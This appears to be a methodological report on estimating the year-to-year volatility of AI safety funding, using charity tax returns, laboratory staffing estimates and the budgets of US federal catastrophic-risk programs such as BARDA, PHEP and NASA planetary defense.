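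The starting point for Astralis is just as uncertain. The roughly $30 million from its first 18 months averages about $20 million a year. If an analyst enters $20 million for 2025, Astralis's funding grows fivefold in 2026, but it grows a little more than threefold if the analyst enters the whole $30 million.

These three funders make up 16 percent of Manifund's 2025 column and 22 percent of its 2026 column, so a growing share of the total comes from round numbers in job postings and staff comments.

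### What recipients' accounts recover

US charities above a certain size must report their total contributions to the IRS every year, even if they never name the donors publicly. Subtracting the grants that appear in public lists leaves the unlisted gifts:

**Unlisted gifts = contributions on the tax return − grants in public lists**

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes enough about its funding to show how much a grants database can miss. ProPublica's collection of its tax returns, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists $25.77 million in contributions for 2021. MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that $15.59 million had come from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.38 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. That leaves $5.8 million from all other donors,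 so a database that listed only foundation grants would have captured at most 23 percent of MIRI's contributions that year.

The subtraction can fail when the funder and the recipient date the same grant differently. MIRI describes a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, but its contributions from all sources that year totaled only $7.63 million. Subtracting gives a slightly negative figure for unlisted gifts, which is impossible. MIRI probably recorded part of the grant in another year, so applying the subtraction to several years together is safer.

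Recipients' announcements can help for years without tax returns. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact had raised $71 million by September 2026, according to its chief executive. Of this, $25.6 million came from a three-year Coefficient Giving grant, and the other $45 million or so came from other donors and Coefficient's other grants.

An announcement that names funders without amounts is less useful. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If Coefficient's $28.7 million grant is part of the total, the other funders together gave at least $1.3 million, but "over $30 million" sets no upper limit on their share.

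Some organizations announce gifts long before any tax return records them. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz in early 2026. Together they are more than 20 times what MIRI received in all of 2024. MIRI names Moskovitz rather than Coefficient as the donor, so the $10 million may never appear on Coefficient's fund pages.

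Formal accounts take longer to appear. The auditor signed MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), which cover 2024, in June 2025. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) for the same year followed in November, almost 11 months after the year ended. The 2023 return was slower. An older copy of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* included the 2023 audit, which the auditor had signed in October 2024, but no tax return later than 2022.

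Sites that republish tax returns add a further delay, though sometimes a short one. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* shows that the IRS received the charity's 2022 return in November 2023 and that Cause IQ posted the figures six weeks later. Anyone including the foundation's $25.0 million of contributions in a 2022 total would have had to wait a year.

### Two cryptocurrency gifts

Tax returns show what a charity received and what it spent, and the two can differ a lot. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The difference was far larger for two charities that received cryptocurrency in 2021.

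An anonymous donor gave MIRI 3,001 units of the cryptocurrency MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Under the terms of the gift, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.59 million became available in 2025.

A series based on award dates counts the whole gift to MIRI in 2021. Spreading it evenly over five years gives $3.1 million a year, more than the donor allowed in each of the first four years. The donor's timetable is a better basis, and it fits the audited accounts. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $6.25 million in funds with donor restrictions, enough to include the $5.59 million of the gift that should have remained.

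The table shows MIRI's contributions and expenses, in millions of dollars, from its tax returns.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 5.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 25.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Expenses | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.31 |

MIRI's contributions were four times as volatile as its spending. From 2021 to 2024, contributions fell by 98 percent, but spending fell by only 4 percent because MIRI drew on its reserves. Its net assets fell by about half, from $29.6 million to $15.2 million. Spending figures alone don't show how much closer MIRI came to needing new donors.

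The Future of Life Institute received a far larger gift from Buterin in the same year, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts at $665 million. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives the institute's total contributions and expenses, shown here in millions of dollars. The grant figures come from accounts in the German parliament's lobby register.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
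|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.5 | 670.5 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 21.1 |
| Expenses | 0.5 | 16.1 | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| Of which grants to charities | – | – | 372.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

Much of the gift's original value was never available to spend. The Future of Life Institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and its accounts show another $150.8 million of investment losses in 2022. Together, these losses equal about two fifths of the contributions it recorded in 2021.

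Most of what remained went to other charities in 2022, and they may have held it for years before spending it. One of them may have been the Future of Life Foundation, which shares officers with the institute and received $25.0 million that year. US nonprofits must list their larger domestic grants in a schedule to Form 990, so an analyst can trace much of the money to at least the next recipient.

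Some of the gift may also appear in the institute's accounts twice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, individual and new donors gave it $85,000 in 2024, and its endowment covered the rest of its spending. But its *Audited Financial Statements* record $21.1 million in donor contributions that year, nearly all of it as investments rather than cash. The institute had started the year with $1.2 million in net assets, far too little to include the endowment. Most likely, another organization holds the endowment and donates from it. If so, adding up the institute's contributions would count part of Buterin's money in 2021 and again in 2024.

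Suppose all other AI safety funding had been exactly $100 million a year from 2020 to 2023. Adding the institute's real figures gives these field totals, in millions of dollars:

| Figure for the institute | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 100.5 | 770.5 | 100.0 | 104.9 | 2.04 |
| All expenses | 100.5 | 116.1 | 479.0 | 116.3 | 1.42 |
| Expenses without the 2022 grants | 100.5 | 116.1 | 106.3 | 116.3 | 0.12 |

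The field's measured volatility changes by a factor of 17 depending on which figure is used for one charity. The last row gives the best estimate of the money that reached people doing the work in those years, but it leaves out anything the recipients of the 2022 grants spent. McAleese's chart uses a different compromise, counting $25 million of cryptocurrency for the institute.

Smaller disagreements remain in later years. McAleese counted $5 million from the institute for 2024, while the institute's accounts show $7.3 million in grants and another $10.1 million for its own programs and administration. The reported grants total can also change between versions of the accounts. For 2023, it was $9.86 million in an earlier version and $9.20 million in the audited one. The difference matches, to within a dollar, a line for contracts and awards that now appears under other programs.

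### The OpenAI Foundation's figures

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these charities, and published figures for it cover several stages of giving. Observer (2026) values its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The table combines Observer's figures with Manifund's, some of which come from Inside Philanthropy.

| Date | Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Paid | About $7.6m | All programs |
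| 2025 | Granted | $40.5m | 208 community nonprofits |
| October 2025 | Pledged | $25bn, without an end date | Health and AI resilience |
| March 2026 | Planned for the year | At least $1bn | All programs |
| June 2026 | In preparation | More than $130m | AI resilience |
| Late September 2026 | Announced | $815m in seven commitments | All programs |
| Late September 2026 | Approved in grant agreements | More than $750m | All programs |
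| Late September 2026 | Paid | Nearly $200m | All programs |

The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year covers approved agreements, so it could meet the goal after paying only a fraction of the money. As of September, it had paid roughly a quarter of what it had approved.

Mixing these stages can produce almost any volatility figure. Suppose an analyst records $7.6 million for 2024 and $40.5 million for 2025. If the analyst then uses the $200 million paid by September 2026 as the 2026 figure, giving grows about fivefold each year and volatility is only 0.05. If the analyst uses the $750 million approved by the same date, volatility is 0.88. Two yearly changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same problem would affect a longer series.

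Only part of this money is for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation describes AI resilience as work on "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which is broader than the definition of AI safety used here. The program covers defenses against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. As of November 1, 2026, the foundation hadn't published a list of the program's grants, so outsiders couldn't tell which ones were for AI safety. Manifund expects $250 million for AI safety in 2026 and lists nothing for 2025.

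The foundation did fund some safety work in 2024. Observer mentions $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. The first grant went to the fund that the Frontier Model Forum set up. The second was for superalignment research, for which OpenAI had announced a $10 million grant program in 2023. A tally that already includes both programs in full should exclude the foundation's grants to avoid double counting.

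### When coverage changes

Coverage is the share of true spending that a source captures in a given year. When it changes, the source shows growth or decline that didn't happen:

**Recorded log change = true log change + ln(this year's coverage ÷ last year's coverage)**

If a field spends $100 million in each of two years, and the source captures 50 percent of that spending in the first year and 80 percent in the second, recorded spending rises from $50 million to $80 million. This is an apparent increase of 60 percent, or a log change of 0.47, even though actual spending was flat.

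A sudden improvement in coverage creates apparent volatility, while a gradual one mostly creates apparent growth. If coverage jumps from 50 to 80 percent and stays there for two more years, flat spending appears to have a volatility of 0.27. If coverage rises by a fifth each year, from 50 to 60, 72 and 86 percent, the same flat spending appears to grow by a steady 20 percent a year, with no volatility. Both kinds of change are likely in AI safety data. When Manifund adds a funder's full grant history to its Trace database, coverage of earlier years can improve too, but if the funder has published only its latest grants, coverage improves only for the latest year.

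Slow publication can also lower coverage when giving rises, as with Coefficient's large grants in 2026. Suppose true funding doubles from $100 million to $200 million, but coverage drops from 80 to 50 percent. Recorded funding then rises by only 25 percent, from $80 million to $100 million.

Even a rough range for coverage shows how far to trust a recorded change. If the record captured between 50 and 80 percent of true funding in each year, a recorded doubling could reflect a true rise of anywhere from 25 to 220 percent, so it would still be safe to say that funding rose. That wouldn't be safe with a recorded rise of 40 percent, because coverage could have jumped from 50 to 80 percent while true funding fell.

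An analyst can estimate the grant database's coverage from recipients' tax returns by choosing a fixed set of charities, adding up the contributions they received each year, and calculating how much of that money appears in the database. One charity isn't enough, as MIRI's 23 percent in 2021 shows, but one large private gift would affect the estimate less in a set of 20 or 30. This method can't measure coverage of laboratory spending, because companies don't file nonprofit tax returns.

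### What laboratories spend on safety

McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year is one of the few public figures for what companies spend on their own safety teams. It multiplies guessed team sizes by salaries and doubles the result to cover other costs. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits typically add about 30 percent to a salary, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. McAleese chose the multiplier of 2 as a rule of thumb based on nonprofit tax returns, in which total expenses were 1.6 times wages for MIRI and 3.3 times wages for Redwood Research.

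| Company | Employees | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Team × cost | McAleese's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $2–8m | $1.6–15m |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $3–12m | $2.9–20m |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6–24m | $6.2–32m |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5–4.5m | $1.2–5.5m |
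| **Total** | | | | | **$12.5–48.5m** | **$32m ($19–54m)** |

The "team × cost" column multiplies each team's size by its cost per person. Using the midpoint of each team's range gives a total of $30.5 million, close to McAleese's $32 million. Anthropic's listed cost per person is below the $720,000 that the doubling rule implies (twice $360,000). Using $720,000 would raise the midpoint total to $33.5 million.

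McAleese's overall range of $19 million to $54 million is narrower than the sum of the four companies' ranges, $12 million to $73 million, because all four companies are unlikely to be at the bottom or top of their ranges by chance. But the errors may be related. If McAleese's definition of safety staff was too narrow at one company, it was probably too narrow at the others, and the true total could easily lie outside the overall range.

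The overhead ratio is another weakness in the estimate. At MIRI's ratio of 1.6, the estimate falls to about $26 million, and at Redwood's 3.3 it rises to about $53 million. MIRI's later accounts support McAleese's figure for MIRI, with ratios of 1.7 for 2023 and 1.5 for 2024. But those accounts have no separate line for computing, one of the largest costs at an AI company. McAleese calls the estimate probably conservative for this reason.

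Computing could easily cost more than salaries. Under McAleese's method, a company with 100 safety researchers at $600,000 each would spend $60 million a year. If each researcher also used $1 million of computing that the $600,000 doesn't include, spending would be $160 million. An outsider without the company's internal records would struggle to tell which figure was right, or how much of the computing served safety research rather than product development.

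The estimate is out of date, and it relied on guesses about team sizes. Updating it would require current team sizes and some idea of how much computing each team uses. If an AI company listed on the stock market, US accounting rules would require it to report its total research and development costs, but not its safety spending separately.

A single estimate of laboratory spending also can't be applied to every year, because assuming that this spending is constant makes total funding look steadier. Suppose recorded grants go from $50 million to $100 million and back to $50 million, so that each change has a log size of 0.69. Adding a constant $32 million for laboratories turns the series into $82 million, $132 million and $82 million, and the log size of each change falls to 0.48.

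### Pledged computing and reassigned engineers

A pledge by OpenAI shows why promises of computing power are hard to count. In July 2023, the company said it would give a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

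The pledge was also smaller than "20 percent" suggests, because it covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent of that amount a year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that yearly portion would be only about 0.6 percent of the total in the fourth year. Counting the pledge as a 2023 commitment would show a large sum in 2023 and a collapse in 2024, although the team apparently never received most of the computing.

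In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. At McAleese's figure of $600,000 per person, they would cost $90 million a year, nearly three times the estimate for all four companies together. If the transfer lasted only three months, they would cost $22.5 million that year.

Only some of this work fits the definition of AI safety funding used here. Keeping attackers from stealing a powerful model, or keeping AI agents from breaking out of a test environment, reduces severe risks, and Coefficient includes security in its own AI safety total. Protecting customers' personal data is privacy work, which McAleese excludes, and keeping a chatbot online is ordinary product reliability. If a third of the engineers did relevant security work, $30 million a year would count.

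McAleese's method estimates what it would cost to fund the people doing safety work, and their number rises when engineers move into it. The safety part of the transfer therefore counts even though Anthropic already employed the engineers and its total spending may not have changed. It counts only for as long as they do that work. Since the split between the three kinds of work is a guess, it makes sense to leave the transfer out of the main series and report it as a separate line.

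### How much the hidden part could change the result

Even without knowing what the hidden money did each year, an analyst can set limits on the total's volatility. The limits come from the variance formula for combined funders, using the two extreme correlations:

**Lowest volatility = |visible share × visible volatility − hidden share × hidden volatility|**

**Highest volatility = visible share × visible volatility + hidden share × hidden volatility**

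Suppose half of all spending is hidden, and volatility is 0.4 for the visible half and 0.2 for the hidden half. The volatility of total spending is then 0.1 if the two halves always move in opposite directions, 0.22 if they are independent, and 0.3 if they always move together. In this example, total spending is less volatile than visible spending whatever the correlation.

That conclusion depends on the hidden money being steady. The table keeps visible volatility at 0.4 and varies the other assumptions.

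| Hidden share of spending | Hidden volatility 0.2 | Hidden volatility 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.72 |

Laboratory payrolls probably belong in the 0.2 column, at least in years without a reorganization, because companies pay salaries every month and usually can't double or halve a research team quickly. Private gifts are closer to the 0.8 column or beyond it. Contributions to MIRI had a volatility of 1.25, although gifts to one charity vary more than gifts to a whole field.

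Ruling out one of the extreme correlations would narrow the range. A strongly negative correlation would require private donors or companies to spend more when the visible funders cut back. That can happen, as when private donors gave to MIRI in early 2026 after its fundraiser fell short, but it would have to happen regularly and on a large scale to cancel out most of the visible swings.

The formula is an approximation that works when changes are small and shares stay roughly constant. Suppose the visible half doubles from $50 million to $100 million while the hidden half shrinks from $50 million to $25 million. The log changes cancel, so the formula predicts no change in the total, but the total rises from $100 million to $125 million. The approximation is useless in a year with a gift several times the size of the rest of the field, like the one in 2021. For that year, the analyst has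 to add up the dollars.

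## Yearly budgets of federal catastrophic-risk programs

Federal budgets are easier to find than records of private gifts because agencies have to publish them. Building a yearly series still takes care, because an emergency spending law, a transfer between accounts or funding for a single spacecraft can change a program's published total severalfold.

Four US programs that guard against catastrophes can serve as comparisons for AI safety funding:

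- NASA's planetary defense program finds asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and tests ways to deflect them.
- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for pandemics and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.
- Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) help 62 state, local and territorial health departments get ready for emergencies.
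- The Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction program helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction.

The table gives budget authority (the legal permission to commit money) in millions of dollars. It leaves out emergency supplemental appropriations and doesn't adjust for inflation. Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Empty cells are missing figures, not zeros.

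| Fiscal year | NASA (NEO Surveyor mission only) | BARDA | PHEP | Cooperative Threat Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | about 508 | | |
| 2018 | | 536.7 | | |
| 2019 | | 561.7 | | |
| 2020 | | 561.7 | about 680 | |
| 2021 | | 596.7 | | |
| 2022 | 142 | | | |
| 2023 | at least 90 | 950 | | |
| 2024 | | 1,015 | | 351.0 |
| 2025 | | 1,015 | 735 | |
| 2026 | 300 | 1,050 | 735 | |

BARDA is the only program here with enough years of data to calculate volatility. Its figures come from HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* and *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund* for 2020 and 2021. Figures for the years since 2023 come from *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that BARDA is part of.

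Several official publications cover the missing years. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Multiyear Budget* covers BARDA from 2022 to 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's *PUBLIC HEALTH EMERGENCY PREPAREDNESS (PHEP)* charts that program's obligations by fiscal year. NASA's budget justifications go back to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations*. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book* has a chapter on Cooperative Threat Reduction.

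BARDA's enacted budget grew 59 percent from 2021 to 2023, but without an enacted figure for 2022, the growth in each year is unknown. The president's request for 2022, $823.4 million, should not fill the gap, because Congress doesn't have to follow requests. Using it would produce a rise of 38 percent followed by one of 15 percent.

### Emergency money

The biggest distortion in any of the four series comes from BARDA's Covid-19 money. HHS lists $18.0 billion in supplemental funding for BARDA in 2020 and $24.9 billion in 2021, 32 and 42 times its regular budget in those years. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how adding this money changes the series.

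| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 562 | 562 | 597 |
| With Covid-19 supplementals | 562 | 18,600 | 25,492 |

BARDA's regular budget, which it could plan around, was flat in 2020 and rose 6 percent in 2021. Its total funding, including the supplementals, grew 33-fold in 2020 and another 37 percent in 2021.

"With supplementals" also needs a definition. HHS reports its figures after transfers and reallocations, so they may not match the amounts in the laws. The figures combine ordinary emergency appropriations with money from the American Rescue Plan, which Congress passed as mandatory spending outside the yearly appropriations process. They exclude a separate $535 million for Ebola vaccines, treatments and tests in 2020, which was almost as much as BARDA's regular budget.

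Budget authority counts all the money in the year Congress provided it, even if agencies used it much later. The HHS emergency fund that contained BARDA's budget had $230.8 billion in budget authority in 2020, after transfers to other agencies. It incurred $145.0 billion in obligations (binding commitments to pay) and ended the year with $86.6 billion uncommitted, so more than a third of the money was still available in 2021. These totals include far more than BARDA, so they don't give BARDA's own obligations, but they show how far obligations can lag behind budget authority.

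Agencies may spend money years after Congress provides it. In 2023, BARDA and a partner institute launched Project NextGen, a program for new vaccines and treatments, with an initial $5 billion in supplemental funding, according to ASPR. That is more than five times BARDA's regular budget for 2023. If the money came from the earlier Covid-19 laws, as seems likely, a budget authority series records it in 2020 or 2021 and shows nothing unusual in 2023. Obligations would show when BARDA signed the contracts, and outlays would show when it paid.

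BARDA's regular funding can also carry over from one year to the next, since Congress usually makes it available for two years. OpenOMB's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund* lists $79.3 million for BARDA in a plan for using money carried over from an earlier year.

The regular budget is the better main series for comparison with AI safety funding, and supplemental appropriations can go in a second series. One-time gifts need to be separated from regular private funding in the same way. Removing BARDA's emergency money but keeping the 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute would exaggerate the volatility of private funding relative to federal funding.

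### Stopgaps and moved money

Agencies often have to write a budget request before Congress has finished the current year's budget, so they compare the request with the stopgap funding level. In early 2018, ASPR described BARDA's $511.7 million request for 2019 as a $3.4 million increase over the stopgap level, which puts that level at $508.3 million. Congress later gave BARDA $536.7 million for 2018, so the request was a $25 million cut from the final 2018 budget.

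The 2017 figure in the table is based on the stopgap level, since stopgaps typically hold funding at the previous year's level. If an analyst also mistook the stopgap level for the final 2018 budget, BARDA would appear to get no increase in 2018 and a 10.5 percent increase in 2019. The actual increases were about 5.6 and 4.7 percent.

ASPR's justification for 2025 likewise lists BARDA at the stopgap level of $950 million for 2024, but the final amount was $1,015 million. Using the placeholder makes a 7 percent increase appear in 2025 instead of 2024. In this case the shift wouldn't affect volatility, which doesn't depend on the order of changes, but it would affect comparisons between BARDA and AI safety funding in a particular year.

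The president's 2027 request moves BARDA's salaries to a new budget line, so an analyst can calculate three different sizes for the proposed cut, depending on how they treat the salaries.

| Comparison | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries in 2026 only | $1,050.0m | $654.4m | −38% |
| No salaries in either year | $944.3m | $654.4m | −31% |
| Salaries in both years | $1,050.0m | $760.1m | −28% |

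The two figures in the first row aren't comparable, although ASPR lists them in the same column of its funding history and explains the difference in a footnote. The last row is the right comparison for BARDA's whole budget. The 2027 figures are only requests, so they don't belong in a series of enacted budgets.

ASPR also restates earlier years to match the new layout. One of its tables gives BARDA $909.3 million for 2025, while the agency's operating plan (ASPR, 2026) gives $1,015 million. Comparing the restated 2025 figure with the original 2026 figure would show a rise of 15 percent instead of 3 percent.

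Larger transfers distort agency totals. In 2019, ASPR took over the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of medical supplies, from CDC. ASPR's subtotal in HHS's operating plan, which excludes pandemic influenza, rose 40 percent that year, from $1,645 million to $2,299 million. Without the stockpile's $604 million, it rose only 3 percent. BARDA's line was unaffected, so following a program's line is safer than following its agency's total.

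A budget line can also move to a different account. ASPR's money used to be part of the HHS emergency fund, but the 2025 budget justification gives it a separate account. To anyone who downloaded only the old account's records, BARDA's new funding would seem to disappear.

BARDA's measured growth also depends on whether the total includes Project BioShield, which BARDA runs but Congress funds separately. BioShield buys medical products for the national stockpile and pays for the last stages of their development. BARDA's main budget line grew 96 percent from 2018 to 2026. Adding BioShield, which rose from $710 million to $850 million, lowers that figure to 52 percent.

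Even the correct budget line doesn't prove that the money was spent as intended. HHS OIG's *Fiscal Year 2018 and 2019 Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* mentions an earlier investigation that found problems in how ASPR accounted for emergency money meant for BARDA. The audit itself covered $4.7 million in spending on salaries and joint projects, less than half a percent of BARDA's regular budget for the two years.

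### One mission in a small program

NASA's planetary defense budget grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, an article by The Planetary Society, an advocacy group. That is an average of about 45 percent a year. Much of the growth came from DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to test whether it could change the asteroid's path. The Planetary Society says that adding DART effectively tripled the program's budget.

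A mission has a fixed cost and an end date, so it makes a small program's budget rise and fall. Suppose a program spends $50 million a year searching for asteroids, and a mission adds $100 million a year for three years. The total triples when the mission starts and falls by two thirds when it ends, while the search budget stays at $50 million. Reporting the program's budget with and without missions shows which changes come from missions.

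In fiscal 2018, NASA renamed its near-Earth object observations program "Planetary Defense" and gave it a higher place in the budget. Searching older documents for the new name would find no funding, although the work already existed.

The next big mission, the NEO Surveyor space telescope, shows that a program can't always spend its enacted budget. Congress provided $142 million for it in 2022, but NASA didn't let the project use most of it, according to *Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a fact sheet from the Alliance for Space Development, another advocacy group. For 2023, the project's plan called for $170 million, but NASA requested only $39.9 million and Congress provided at least $90 million.

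If the project got exactly $90 million in 2023, its enacted budget fell 37 percent that year. But if NASA let it use less than half of the 2022 money, at most $71 million, the amount it could use rose by at least 27 percent. This increase would show up in outlays but not in budget authority. It would appear with a delay, because the project pays for some work in years after it signs the contract.

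For 2026, Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than the $266.3 million the president requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. According to the same article, NASA also has money for 2026 from outside the regular spending bill, through a separate law that provided $10 billion over six years. Most of that is for human spaceflight, so it affects NASA's total much more than its planetary defense budget.

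An analyst also has to decide which missions count as planetary defense. The asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, and NASA was considering reusing an existing mission to study it. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA OIG, 2025) notes that the 2026 budget request proposed ending that mission. An analyst could classify the mission's cost as planetary defense, based on its new purpose, or as planetary science, based on its original one.

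The Congressional Research Service's table of NASA figures for 2019 to 2024 generally includes supplemental funding, rescissions, transfers and reprogramming (money that NASA moved from one activity to another). Other sources give the amount that Congress originally enacted, so a series should use only one type of figure.

### Grants and accounts that span several years

PHEP is the simplest of the four programs, because it makes similar grants to the same 62 health departments every year. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that lobbies for more public health money, lists PHEP's funding as $735 million in both 2025 and 2026. The figure for 2020 is an estimate. PHEP received $919 million in 2003 (Trust for America's Health, 2022) and had lost 26 percent of its funding by early 2020 (Trust for America's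 Health, 2020), which leaves about $680 million.

Adjusted for inflation, the drop since 2003 was 48 percent. Such a gradual decline barely affects volatility, but the private and federal series should still either both use current dollars or both be adjusted for inflation.

CDC's *PHEP Cooperative Agreement Notice of Funding Opportunity* offered $3.06 billion in grants over five years from July 2019. That is about $612 million a year, roughly a tenth less than the estimated appropriation for 2020. Some of the difference probably pays for the field staff and training that CDC provides to health departments, which CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP)* (2026) lists separately from the grants.

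The July start also delays outlays. If health departments spend a $612 million award evenly over 12 months, only $153 million of it falls in the fiscal year that ends in September, and the other $459 million falls in the next one. A cut to PHEP would therefore show up mainly in the following year's outlays.

Older grant records can mix two programs, because CDC used to offer PHEP money together with grants from the Hospital Preparedness Program, which ASPR now runs. An analyst adding up awards would have to separate the two programs, or funding would appear to drop when the joint offer ended. *Public Health Preparedness Funding* (Watson, Watson and Sell, 2017) reviews the budgets of the main HHS preparedness programs for the years up to 2017.

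Cooperative Threat Reduction received $350,999,000 for fiscal year 2024, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* on OpenOMB, a website that republishes the Office of Management and Budget's instructions on when agencies may use their money. The President signed the appropriation into law on March 23, 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year, but the Defense Department could commit the money until September 2026. The whole amount counts as 2024 budget authority, but if the department had committed it evenly over the three fiscal years, obligations would have been $117 million a year.

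Because of this overlap, obligations in 2026 could come from three different appropriations. A late budget or a one-year cut might hardly affect obligations if the program still had older money to use. Obligations could also jump in a year with a flat budget if the program was committing money left over from earlier years.

The program's 2025 budget is harder to find than usual because Congress funded the government for the whole year through a stopgap law that didn't set out the text for each account. The Office of Management and Budget's *Technical Supplement to the 2026 Budget* (2025) therefore gives the administration's proposed wording for defense accounts instead of enacted 2025 text. The Defense Department's later reports on what it received are a better source for 2025 than the law.

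For 2026, Congress again made the money available for three years. The Office of Management and Budget's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* (2026) is a second version of the instructions for that money, approved on May 22, with four months left in the fiscal year. Outside contributions to the program go into a separate account, and leaving them out makes little difference because OpenOMB's *Contributions to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* lists only $3.7 million, about 1 percent of the 2024 appropriation.

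### Money that Congress provided but agencies didn't use

A program can lose money after Congress has funded it if Congress cancels the money or the administration withholds it. Suppose a program gets $100 million a year, commits all of it, and pays out half that year and half the next. In year 2, $40 million is canceled or withheld. The table gives the totals for years 2, 3 and 4, in millions of dollars.

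| What happens to the $40m | Budget authority | Obligations | Outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress cancels it in year 2 | 60, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 100 | 80, 80, 100 |
| The agency holds it until it expires | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 100 | 80, 80, 100 |
| The agency releases it a year late | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 140, 100 | 80, 100, 120 |

Budget authority shows the cut only if Congress cancels the money. Outlays fall in all three cases, but a 40 percent cut in one year appears as a smaller dip that can last two years. Outlays also don't show whether Congress or the agency caused the cut. Obligations show its size and timing most clearly, so they are the best check on an enacted budget.

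This matters most for 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Congress canceled money for foreign aid and public broadcasting at the President's request, but this didn't reduce any of these four programs. The enacted figures don't show whether the administration withheld or delayed the programs' money. An analyst could check this by comparing each program's budget authority with its obligations on USAspending, the government's public spending database, after the deadline for obligating the money. For Cooperative Threat Reduction's 2026 money, that deadline is in the autumn of 2028.

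The instructions that OpenOMB republishes can give an earlier warning, because they include a line for appropriations that an agency isn't allowed to commit. That line was zero for Cooperative Threat Reduction's 2024 money, but the agency itself could still have spent the money slowly, as NASA did with NEO Surveyor in 2022.

### Two government AI safety bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute do publicly funded work on AI safety. They are useful cases because they cover the same subject as the private funders, but neither has a long or clear budget record.

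CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has no appropriation of its own. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, which directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, with up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

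The words "up to" make $10 million a maximum, but a later letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), describes it as the amount allocated to CAISI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives CAISI's current budget as $11.0 million and requests $28.0 million for 2027. The request is 155 percent more than NIST's figure for the current budget and 180 percent more than the letter's figure. Counting all $55 million as the government's AI safety budget would give a total five times CAISI's budget.

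NIST's overall budget is a poor substitute for CAISI's. The account that funds NIST's laboratories grew by $392 million (46 percent) in 2026, to about $1.2 billion. But according to NIST's own figures, the budget for its laboratory programs fell 2 percent, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The account's growth came from $405.3 million for projects, many of them outside NIST, that members of Congress had chosen.

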